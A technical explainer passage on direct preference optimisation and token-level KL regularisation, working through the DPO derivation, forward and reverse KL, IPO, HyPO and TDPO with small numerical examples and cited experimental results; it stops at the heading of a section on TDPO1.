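# Token-level KL regularisation in direct preference optimisation: what it does, what it costs and when it destabilises training

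## Preference training, the reference model and KL divergence

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers where a person or an automatic judge preferred one answer to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in fewer steps. In RLHF, developers first train a separate model to score answers, then train the language model to earn high scores. Both methods raise the probability of better answers while keeping the model close to a frozen earlier version of itself.

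Researchers usually measure a model's distance from the reference model, its earlier version, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise. RLHF subtracts a KL penalty from the reward. DPO's loss is derived from that penalised objective but contains no explicit KL term. Starting with TDPO in 2024, researchers have added a KL term for each token to the DPO loss.

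DPO is still in use. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on post-training, Nathan Lambert lists four model families from the second half of 2025 whose developers used DPO or a close relative: SmolLM 3, Olmo 3, LFM2 and Nemotron 3. He thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one.

### Tokens, logits and preference pairs

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. It produces a response one token at a time. At each step it uses the prefix (the prompt and the response tokens so far) to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials to give a probability for every possible next token.

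The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken at its own prefix. With x for the prompt, y for a response of T tokens and y_<t for the tokens before position t:

π(y | x) = π(y_1 | x) · π(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π(y_T | x, y_<T)

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so any statement about the log-probability of a response breaks down into statements about its tokens.

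A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, the chosen response y_w and the rejected response y_l. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used implementation, gives a minimal example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen response is "blue" and the rejected response is "green". Suppose the vocabulary holds only three words, and before training the model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to "blue", 0.3 to "grey" and 0.2 to "green". After some training, these probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

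### The RLHF objective

The model in training is the policy, π_θ. The frozen model beside it is the reference model, π_ref, usually the checkpoint from which training started. RLHF fits a reward model r(x, y) to human comparisons and then looks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ(· | x) || π_ref(· | x) )

The average is over prompts x from a dataset and responses y sampled from the current policy. Training on such responses is called on-policy, whereas DPO normally trains offline, on a fixed dataset. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

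The KL penalty is needed because the reward model is an estimate, accurate only for responses like those it was trained on. A policy that maximises the estimated reward without the penalty learns to exploit the model's errors. Lambert describes the results in *Regularization*, a chapter of a book on RLHF: repeated text, sudden switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches wildly wrong answers. Rafailov and colleagues add that the constraint preserves variety, since an unconstrained policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

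Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the decline in performance on earlier tasks correlated closely with the KL divergence between the original and the trained model (R² = 0.96). This correlation doesn't show that a KL penalty would have prevented the decline, but it does make KL sensible to monitor.

The case for the penalty is weaker where the reward is hard to exploit. In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert notes that several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. In one recipe that Lambert worked on, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the team set β to zero. Those systems mostly learn from answers that a program can check. Preference training has no such checker, because its reward is always inferred from somebody's judgement, so the original argument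 for the penalty still mostly applies. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, most RLHF implementations still penalise KL from a reference model.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. The KL divergence is itself an average under the policy, of log(π_θ / π_ref), so the whole objective fits inside one average. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

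E[ log( π_θ(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't one, because it does not sum to one over all responses. Let Z(x) be the sum it does have:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing the denominator by Z(x) makes it a proper distribution, and the expression becomes a KL divergence minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x). The KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

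π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one response's reward is one unit higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1, the default in the 2023 paper.

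Nobody can compute this policy directly, since Z(x) sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are already about 10^47 responses of ten tokens. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. The reward is β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

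What removes the leftover term is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference in their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards mean a 50% chance either way, a gap of one unit means 73%, and a gap of two means 88%. Now substitute the expression for the reward. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), and the subtraction cancels it. (Had the responses answered different prompts, the difference of two incomputable terms would remain.) The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded preference, with the trainable policy in the place of π_opt:

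L_DPO = −log σ( β · log[ π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β · log[ π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. The quantity inside σ is called the margin. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. In the three-word example, the log-ratio of "blue" has risen to log(0.7/0.5) = 0.336 and that of "green" has fallen to log(0.1/0.2) = −0.693. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.103 and the loss is 0.643.

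Dropping log Z(x) loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They also prove that each class of reward functions related in this way contains exactly one of the form β times a log-ratio, provided the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

The reference model appears in the loss because the original objective included a KL penalty. Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) also make this point in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*. Computing the loss requires only the log-probabilities of the tokens in the two responses, but Rafailov and colleagues did measure KL when they evaluated their models. On a film-review task with a small model, GPT-2-large, they compared reward with KL over 22 training runs of several methods,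 and DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL.

### Forward and reverse KL

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = Σ_i P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The order of the arguments matters because KL(P || Q) is an average under P. Reverse KL, the one in the RLHF objective, is KL(π_θ || π_ref), an average under the policy. Forward KL is KL(π_ref || π_θ), an average under the reference. These names are common but not universal. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use "reverse" for KL(π_ref || π_θ), so it is safest to check the formula.

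| Next token | Reference | Policy | Log-ratio | Term in forward KL | Term in reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.336 | −0.1682 | 0.2355 |
| grey | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.405 | 0.1216 | −0.0811 |
| green | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.693 | 0.1386 | −0.0693 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | 0.0920 | 0.0851 |

The two totals, about 0.092 and 0.085 nats, are close because the two distributions are similar. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) points out that the forward and reverse KL have the same gradient to first order when two distributions nearly coincide. A policy that starts as a copy of its reference will therefore behave much the same under either divergence at first.

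The difference between forward and reverse KL becomes clear when the policy is far from the reference. If the policy's probabilities are 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001, so that "green" has almost none, forward KL rises to 0.89, because the reference still gives "green" a weight of 0.2 and the logarithm there is large. Reverse KL rises only to 0.23, because the policy's own weight on "green" is negligible. If that weight were zero, forward KL would be infinite and reverse KL about 0.24. Reverse KL is the larger of the two when the policy gives more weight to a token that the reference would hardly ever produce. With the policy at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the reference changed to 0.5, 0.499 and 0.001, reverse KL is 0.51 and forward KL is 0.28.

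Forward KL is mass-covering, meaning that it pushes the policy to keep some probability wherever the reference has any. Reverse KL is mode-seeking. It penalises the policy for putting probability where the reference has little, but allows it to drop most of what the reference might produce and concentrate on one part.

Zucchet and Linderman make this contrast more precise for distillation, the training of a student model to imitate a teacher. At an optimum of the forward KL, the student's entropy (the spread of its next-token distribution) exceeds the teacher's on average by exactly the KL that remains between them. No such rule holds for reverse KL. In their toy model, minimising reverse KL usually left the student with less entropy than the teacher, but with more once the teacher became too hard to match. Reverse KL therefore tends to be mode-seeking but is not guaranteed to be. These results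 are only a guide to preference training, where the model is meant to stay near the reference rather than match it, and the preference data push it away.

### From single tokens to whole responses

The KL in the RLHF objective compares distributions over whole responses, which nobody can enumerate. The chain rule expresses it through next-token distributions:

KL( π_θ(· | x) || π_ref(· | x) ) = E_{y from π_θ} [ Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) || π_ref(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

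The term inside the sum is the per-token KL, the divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions at one prefix. The proof starts from the fact that the log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. We then average this sum over responses sampled from the policy. The log-ratio at position t doesn't depend on later tokens, so averaging it over the token at t, with the prefix held fixed, gives the per-token KL at that prefix.

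When the KL divergence over full responses is calculated from per-token KLs, the prefixes must be sampled from the first distribution in the divergence, which is the policy for reverse KL and the reference model for forward KL. Summing the per-token KLs along one given response, whatever its source, gives the sequential KL, which is a different quantity from the KL over full responses.

A two-token example shows how far the average sequential KL over a dataset can be from the KL between whole responses. Suppose the policy's first token is A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, while the reference is split evenly. After A, the two models have the same distribution over the second token. After B, their distributions differ again, 90/10 against 50/50. The reverse KL is 0.368 at each position where they differ, so the KL between whole responses is 0.368 + 0.1 × 0.368, or 0.405. The sequential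 KL of a dataset response is 0.368 if it begins with A and 0.736 if it begins with B. The average over a dataset equals 0.405 only if one response in ten begins with B, the same proportion as in responses sampled from the policy.

DPO's data rarely satisfy such a condition. Rafailov and colleagues' scheme samples both responses from the reference model, but in practice developers reuse public datasets that other models wrote. Even in the ideal case, a sequential KL on these responses estimates only the forward divergence, and only when averaged over both responses in each pair, because the judge's selection skews the chosen ones. A sequential KL is still a legitimate training term, since, as Zucchet and Linderman observe, the source of the text and the direction of the divergence are separate choices once an objective is written token by token. But a penalty on dataset responses measures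 drift along those responses and can miss drift elsewhere.

### Three uses of "token-level KL"

The phrase "token-level KL" has at least three meanings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows common RLHF practice and approximates the KL penalty at a token by β times the log-ratio of the one token that the policy produced. The log-ratio can be negative. In the example, it is 0.336 for "blue" and −0.693 for "green". The average of the three possible values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is the reverse KL, 0.085, so the log-ratio of a token sampled from the policy can serve as an estimate of it. If the token comes from a dataset instead, the average log-ratio is not guaranteed to equal the reverse KL.

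The per-token KL itself is a sum over the full vocabulary. It is never negative, and it depends only on the prefix. After "The sky is", for example, the reverse KL is 0.085 whether the next word in the dataset is "blue" or "green". Computing it requires both models' probabilities for every vocabulary entry, whereas a log-ratio requires only one probability from each model.

Finally, the phrase can refer to a penalty that developers add to the training loss, which may use log-ratios or full-vocabulary divergences. In classic RLHF, the KL estimate lowers the reward of a sampled response, whereas a penalty in the loss contributes its own gradient. Tang and Munos discuss token-level KL losses of this kind in open-source RLHF code. Ordinary DPO has log-ratios for every token of both responses, but no full-vocabulary divergence or separate penalty.

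## What ordinary DPO constrains at each token

Because a response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, the margin in DPO's loss is also a sum over tokens:

margin = β · Σ_t log[ π_θ(y_w,t | x, y_w,<t) / π_ref(y_w,t | x, y_w,<t) ] − β · Σ_t log[ π_θ(y_l,t | x, y_l,<t) / π_ref(y_l,t | x, y_l,<t) ]

For a 200-token response and a vocabulary of 50,000, the policy computes 10 million next-token probabilities, and only 200 of them enter the loss. The rest affect the loss only through the softmax, which makes the probabilities at each prefix sum to one.

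In the three-word example, the policy with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the one with 0.7, 0.299 and 0.001 have the same log-ratio for "blue". If the prefix occurs in only one of the two responses and the next token there is "blue", this position contributes the same amount to the loss under both policies. But the forward KL is 0.09 for the first policy and 0.89 for the second.

Training also changes the logits of tokens that are absent from the data. If "blue" belongs to the chosen response, a gradient step raises its logit and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability under the policy. At the start, the logits of "blue", "grey" and "green" change in the proportions 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. The calculation does not use the reference model's probabilities for "grey" and "green", so nothing in the loss pulls "green" back towards its reference probability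 of 0.2 once it has fallen.

When two responses begin with the same tokens, ordinary DPO places no constraint on the policy at those tokens. Their log-ratios appear in both sums and cancel exactly, so the loss is the same however far the policy drifts on them.

### DPO as a sequence of decisions

The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the same loss one token at a time. In this version, the state is the prefix s, the action is the next token a, and adding the token to the prefix gives the next state, s′. The process stops at the end-of-sequence token. Each token can have its own reward, r(s, a).

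Let V(s) be the value of a prefix, meaning the most that a policy can expect to earn from there on, after KL penalties. The optimal policy then satisfies

β · log[ π_opt(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

A token's log-ratio times β is therefore its immediate reward plus the change it makes to the value of the prefix. When we add these up over a response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the response's reward minus the value of the prompt. The value of the prompt equals β · log Z(x) from the original derivation, and it cancels between the two responses as before.

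A small example shows how credit moves to earlier tokens. Suppose each response has two tokens, first A or B and then C or D, and the reference model gives each option a probability of 50%. The response "A C" has a reward of 1, all other responses have a reward of 0, and β is 1. The optimal policy chooses A 65% of the time and, after A, chooses C 73% of the time. The log-ratio is 0.26 for A and 0.38 for C, so A receives part of the credit even though the response is rewarded only if C follows.

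The Q in the paper's title is the Q-function of reinforcement learning, which gives the expected future return after an action. A softmax over Q/β yields the optimal policy, so a language model's logits, multiplied by β, are the Q-function for some reward. Adding the same constant to every logit at a prefix changes the Q-function but not the policy. Rewards whose Q-functions differ only by such constants imply the same preferences, as with rewards for whole responses. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that β times a log-ratio can represent any token-level reward up to such a difference.

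The theorem describes what DPO can represent, but what it learns depends on the data. If the comparisons covered every possible response, they would determine the policy at every token. A real dataset typically has only two responses per prompt, and the loss depends only on each response's total log-ratio, so many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the data equally well.

The paper gives encouraging but slight evidence that DPO finds a sensible allocation. The researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 and been offered 38,000. The researchers altered a correct summary so that the offer became 250,000 and the entry-level job became a management position. The token log-ratios changed mainly at these two errors. The researchers call this a qualitative observation that needs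 larger studies.

They also tested the theory's implication that searching for likely responses under a DPO policy amounts to searching for high-reward ones. Keeping the five most likely partial responses at each step raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by 10–15% over ordinary decoding. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they took as a sign of over-optimising the learned reward.

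### Why only the margin matters

Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +3 and the rejected response has a log-ratio of 0. The margin is 0.3 and the loss is 0.554. Log-ratios of −2 and −5 give the same margin and loss. In the first case, the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to produce the chosen response, and equally likely to produce the rejected one. In the second, it produces the chosen response at 14% of the reference model's rate and the rejected response at 0.7%, and the probability that both have lost has gone to responses outside the pair.

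The gradient with respect to the two log-probabilities is also the same in both cases. It pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected response's down, each with a magnitude of 0.043. Nothing in the DPO loss therefore moves the second policy back to the first.

An identity in *From r to Q* gives this missing information a precise meaning. If responses come from the reference model, their average log-ratio is minus the forward KL:

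E_{y from π_ref} [ log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] = −KL( π_ref(· | x) || π_θ(· | x) )

So when both responses in each pair come from the reference model, minus the average of their two log-ratios estimates the forward KL, which measures how far the policy has moved. In the example with −2 and −5, the average is −3.5, and if that were typical of the dataset, the forward KL would be 3.5 nats. But DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, not on their average. The identity also implies that these log-ratios must fall on average as the policy moves away from the reference model, which is one reason the chosen response often becomes less likely during training.

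### Near-certain preferences and IPO

Even the difference between the log-ratios may have no effective limit. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that β stops keeping the policy close to the reference when preferences are close to certain. Suppose judges always prefer y_w to y_l. The Bradley–Terry model can produce a preference probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. The optimal policy scales the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), and an infinite gap divided by β is still infinite, so the rejected response gets a probability of zero whatever the value of β.

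When a pair's label never varies, no finite log-ratio gap minimises the DPO loss, whatever the value of β, because −log σ(margin) keeps falling as the margin grows. The margin is β times the gap, so a margin of 5 requires a gap of 50 when β is 0.1 and a gap of 5 when β is 1. A larger β therefore lets the policy reach a given loss with a smaller gap.

Judges disagree, but a small sample may not show it. If 80% of judges prefer one response, three randomly chosen judges will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single label can never show disagreement. Azar and colleagues think RLHF is less vulnerable to this problem because its reward model, usually regularised during training, doesn't fit the labels perfectly. The reward gaps therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still balance them. DPO loses this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

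Their reply is identity preference optimisation (IPO). They first define a family of objectives that maximise some increasing function of the preference probability, minus a KL penalty. If the function is the log-odds, which is unbounded, the result is DPO. IPO uses the preference probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. Let h be the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's. Up to a constant factor, the loss for a pair is

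L_IPO = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1 the target for h is 5, and with β = 1 it is 0.5. The loss rises again when h exceeds its target, so a larger β now keeps the policy closer to the reference.

Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a choice between two actions. The reference policy gives each action equal probability, and judges always prefer the first. DPO converges to choosing the first action every time. IPO chooses it with probability σ(0.5/β), which is 99% for β = 0.1, 62% for β = 1 and 51% for β = 10. They found the same contrast when they trained three-action policies for 18,000 steps on three recorded comparisons. These are toy problems, and the paper has no language-model experiments.

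IPO still has the weakness shown in the +3 and −2 example, because its loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) criticises IPO for controlling the ratio between two responses but not each response's distance from the reference. Azar and colleagues give an example in their own appendix with three actions, of which the data compare only two. The loss fixes the ratio between those two and leaves the third free, so a policy that gives the third action a third of the probability can have the same loss as one that gives it 97%.

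### Responses outside the data

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalise this gap in *The Importance of Online Data* using coverage, meaning how well the reference model's responses represent those the trained policy might produce. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, a strong condition requiring that no policy under consideration gives any response more than C times its reference probability, for some fixed C. Without it, a policy can fit the true reward almost perfectly on reference responses and still have an infinite reverse KL.

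In the proof, the reference model produces only two of three possible responses. Suppose it gives them probability 0.5 each, while the policy gives them 0.45 each and the third response 0.1. The first two responses have equal log-ratios, so the margin between them is zero, as it was at the start. But the policy's reverse KL from the reference is infinite, because the policy sometimes produces the third response and the reference never does.

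A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so a real model's divergence would be finite, but it can still be very large for long responses. If the reference model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 1 in 10,000, the whole response has a probability of 10^−400. A policy that produces this response 10% of the time has a reverse KL of about 92 nats. Song and colleagues prove similar results for IPO's reverse KL and for DPO's forward KL.

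RLHF avoids this problem under a weaker condition, because it measures the KL on the policy's own responses. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the best policy for those scores has a reverse KL of at most 2R/β. The reference model has no KL penalty, so a policy that does better overall can't have a penalty larger than its gain in reward, which is at most 2R. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy, and a policy within the limit can still make some responses far more likely than the reference does.

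Moving probability to responses outside the data is sometimes correct. In one of Song and colleagues' simulations, 100 responses were described by the same 16 numerical features, and the data covered only 50 of the responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. In another simulation, 500 responses shared no features, and the data covered half of them. DPO again shifted probability to the unseen responses, but the data gave no information about whether they were good.

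The problem also grows as training proceeds, according to Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. When the margin m is small, DPO's loss is approximately

log 2 − m/2 + m²/8

The linear term increases the margin and the squared term limits it. If both responses come from the current policy, the squared term has the same gradient as the reverse KL, up to a constant factor. Data from the reference model meet this condition only at the start of training, when the two models are identical. Once the policy has moved, the squared term restrains it only on responses like the reference model's, and can push probability towards other responses. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two gradients in a four-action example for β between 0.05 and 1. The gradients agreed closely when β was large, but the agreement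 fell quickly at small β, and they could point in opposing directions.

### HyPO: measuring KL on fresh samples

Song and colleagues' remedy is hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which adds the missing divergence to the loss:

L_HyPO = L_DPO + λ · KL( π_θ(· | x) || π_ref(· | x) )

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on pairs from the dataset and also samples two new responses from the current policy for each of a set of dataset prompts. The new responses don't need preference labels, because the KL estimate uses only their log-ratios. The update lowers the probability of the sample with the higher log-ratio and raises that of the other. It can therefore act on a response that the policy has started to favour but that is absent from the dataset. The estimate uses the log-ratio of the whole response, so HyPO still doesn't compare the policy's and reference model's full next-token distributions.

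The main experiment trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with three random seeds for each method. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The drop in KL is large compared with the variation between seeds. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where both methods had standard deviations of about 2.5 percentage points. HyPO also limited the drift better than DPO when the researchers trained the larger model for five epochs (passes through the data). HyPO's win rates remained below those of PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method for RLHF.

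The results for general chat are harder to interpret because the HyPO run also had an explicit length penalty, so the KL term may not account for all of the difference from DPO. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline, the length-corrected win rate was 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, the original model scored 8.10, the DPO model 7.75 and the HyPO model 8.09.

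HyPO uses less memory than PPO because it doesn't need a reward model or a value network. But sampling makes it much slower than DPO. The summarisation runs took 4–5 hours on four GPUs, compared with 1–2 hours for DPO, and an epoch of chat training took 18 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 3 hours for DPO.

### What a weaker constraint does to individual tokens

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured how β affects ordinary DPO. They started from two 7-billion-parameter models already fine-tuned to follow instructions, a Mistral model and Tulu 2. They trained both on UltraFeedback's 64,000 pairs and selected checkpoints by validation loss. The scores below are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 results. The last column is the share of validation pairs in which the Mistral policy gave the chosen response a higher probability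 than the rejected one.

| β | Mistral score | Tulu 2 score | Mistral pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 | 43.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 49.5% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | 51.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | degenerate | 70.4% |

The best β was well below the customary 0.1, but lowering it slightly further hurt both models. This sensitivity is consistent with Azar and colleagues' argument, which concerns the end point of training. Liu and colleagues stopped long before the margins could grow without limit, and β affects how far a policy moves before training stops.

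The last column also reflects the fact that DPO's loss depends only on the margin. For the Mistral model at β = 0.1, the chosen response had the higher log-ratio in 72% of pairs but the higher probability in fewer than half. In many pairs, training had raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, but not enough to reverse the reference model's ranking.

Removing the reference model from the loss gave worse results. The best Mistral run without it scored 12.84, and its answers were about twice as long as those of the best DPO run. A stronger reference helped in some cases. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as its reference, the Mistral model reached 20.25 at β = 1, but Tulu 2 with the same reference never beat its starting score. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained.

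They then averaged each vocabulary token's log-ratio over the validation responses, using Mistral models trained with different values of β. Most tokens became somewhat less likely, and a small set changed drastically. With a smaller β, more tokens changed by a large amount. A log-ratio of −10 means the policy gives a token about 1/22,000 of its former probability.

Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token had lost the most probability, and it lost more as β fell. Making this token less likely tends to lengthen answers, and a smaller β generally did produce longer outputs. At β = 0.01, the average length of the Mistral model's answers had risen from 205 to 359. Liu and colleagues conclude that a constraint on whole responses doesn't effectively prevent extreme changes to single tokens. DPO's loss allows such changes because it sums the log-ratios of a response's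 tokens. If 100 tokens have log-ratios of +0.1 and one has −10, the total is zero, the same as if the policy had never changed.

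## How a KL term for every token enters the loss

Under ordinary DPO, the policy moves away from its reference faster on rejected responses than on chosen ones. In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the sequential KL on both kinds of response while training a model with DPO to write positive film reviews, and found that the gap kept widening. Their method, TDPO, adds sequential KLs to the DPO loss to control this drift.

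They suspect that the mode-seeking reverse KL in DPO's objective causes the gap, but part of the gap may have a simpler cause. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.9, raising the token's logit by 2 takes its probability to 0.985 and produces a forward KL of 0.11. Lowering the logit by 2 takes the probability to 0.55 and produces a forward KL of 0.29. Lowering a predictable token's logit therefore moves the distribution further from the reference than raising it by the same amount. For tokens with a reference probability below one half, raising the logit has the larger effect.

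### An objective for each prefix

Like *From r to Q*, TDPO treats text generation as a sequence of decisions, each of which adds a token z to a prefix s. The difference lies in the value functions, which in TDPO describe the reference model:

- Q_ref(s, z) is the total reward to expect from there on if z follows s and the reference model writes the rest.
- V_ref(s) is the average of Q_ref(s, z) over tokens sampled from the reference model.
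- The advantage, A_ref(s, z) = Q_ref(s, z) − V_ref(s), is how much better z is than the reference model's average choice.

At each prefix, TDPO looks for the next-token distribution that maximises

E_{z from π_θ} [ A_ref(s, z) ] − β · KL( π_θ(· | s) || π_ref(· | s) )

The penalty is a reverse KL, as in RLHF. Zeng and colleagues modelled the TDPO objective on trust region policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in limited steps. They prove that if a policy's average advantage is at least zero at every prefix, its expected reward is at least as high as the reference model's. The best policy for the TDPO objective meets this condition. The reference model scores zero on the objective, so the best policy must score at least zero, which requires an average advantage of at least β times its KL.

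Improving on the reference model is a weaker goal than solving the RLHF problem. In the earlier example, the first token is A or B, the second is C or D, only "A C" has a reward of 1, and the reference model gives each option a probability of 50%. If the reference model finishes the response, A leads to the reward half the time, so Q_ref is 0.5 for A and 0 for B. With β = 1, TDPO's best policy chooses A 62% of the time. The RLHF optimum chooses A 65% of the time because its value functions account for the improved policy choosing C more often after A. The difference grows as β shrinks. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A are about 150 to 1 for TDPO and 11,000 to 1 for RLHF.

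The solution follows the same steps as DPO's, one prefix at a time. V_ref(s) is the same for every next token, so it drops out of the maximisation:

π_opt(z | s) = π_ref(z | s) · exp( Q_ref(s, z)/β ) / Z(s)

Z(s), the partition function, is the sum that makes the probabilities at this prefix add up to 1. Solving for Q_ref gives

Q_ref(s, z) = β · log[ π_opt(z | s) / π_ref(z | s) ] + β · log Z(s)

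### Why the partition functions no longer cancel

To connect these token values with preference labels, Zeng and colleagues assume that a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards. The advantage of the token y_t is then its own reward plus the change it makes to the value of the prefix. As in *From r to Q*, the intermediate values cancel over a whole response, which leaves

r(x, y) = V_ref(x) + Σ_t A_ref(s_t, y_t)

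V_ref(x) is the same for both responses and cancels, so the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( Σ_t A_ref(s_w,t, y_w,t) − Σ_t A_ref(s_l,t, y_l,t) )

where s_w,t and s_l,t are the prefixes of the chosen and rejected responses at position t.

In ordinary DPO, both responses share a single partition function, Z(x), whereas TDPO has a separate one, Z(s), for every prefix s. Once one response has continued with "The sky is blue" and the other with "The sky is green", their prefixes differ, and so do their values of Z(s). If the responses differ in length, the longer one also has more of these terms. *TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a term depending only on the prefix cancels when two tokens compete at the same prefix, but not when they follow different prefixes.

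In TDPO, the partition functions cancel within each position instead. V_ref(s) is the average of Q_ref(s, z) under the reference model, so it contains the same β · log Z(s). Subtracting V_ref from Q_ref removes that term and leaves

A_ref(s, z) = β · log[ π_opt(z | s) / π_ref(z | s) ] − β · E_{z′ from π_ref} [ log( π_opt(z′ | s) / π_ref(z′ | s) ) ]

The average log-ratio under the reference model is minus the forward KL, by the same identity as for whole responses. Therefore

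A_ref(s, z) = β · log[ π_opt(z | s) / π_ref(z | s) ] + β · KL( π_ref(· | s) || π_opt(· | s) )

The objective began with a reverse KL, but the result contains a forward KL. The reverse KL determines the form of the best policy, in which log-ratios stand for values. The forward KL comes from V_ref, an average over the reference model's choices. It shifts all the log-ratios at a prefix by the same amount, so that their average under the reference model is zero, as the average of an advantage must be. After "The sky is", for example, adding the forward KL of 0.092 changes the log-ratios of "blue", "grey" and "green" from 0.336, −0.405 and −0.693 to 0.429, −0.313 and −0.601. The new values average to zero when weighted by the reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

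The formula holds in the two-token example. The reward gap between "A C" and "B C" is 1. Under TDPO's best policy for β = 1, the log-ratios add up to 0.60 for "A C" and −0.28 for "B C", a gap of 0.88. The sequential forward KLs are 0.15 and 0.03, and their difference of 0.12 accounts for the rest of the reward gap.

The KL term in TDPO comes from evaluating tokens by what the reference model would do next. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues use the optimal policy's value functions instead, so all the prefix terms cancel. Under the RLHF optimum, the gap between the log-ratios of the same two responses is exactly 1, with no KL term, so ordinary DPO doesn't omit anything.

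### TDPO1: a difference between two KLs

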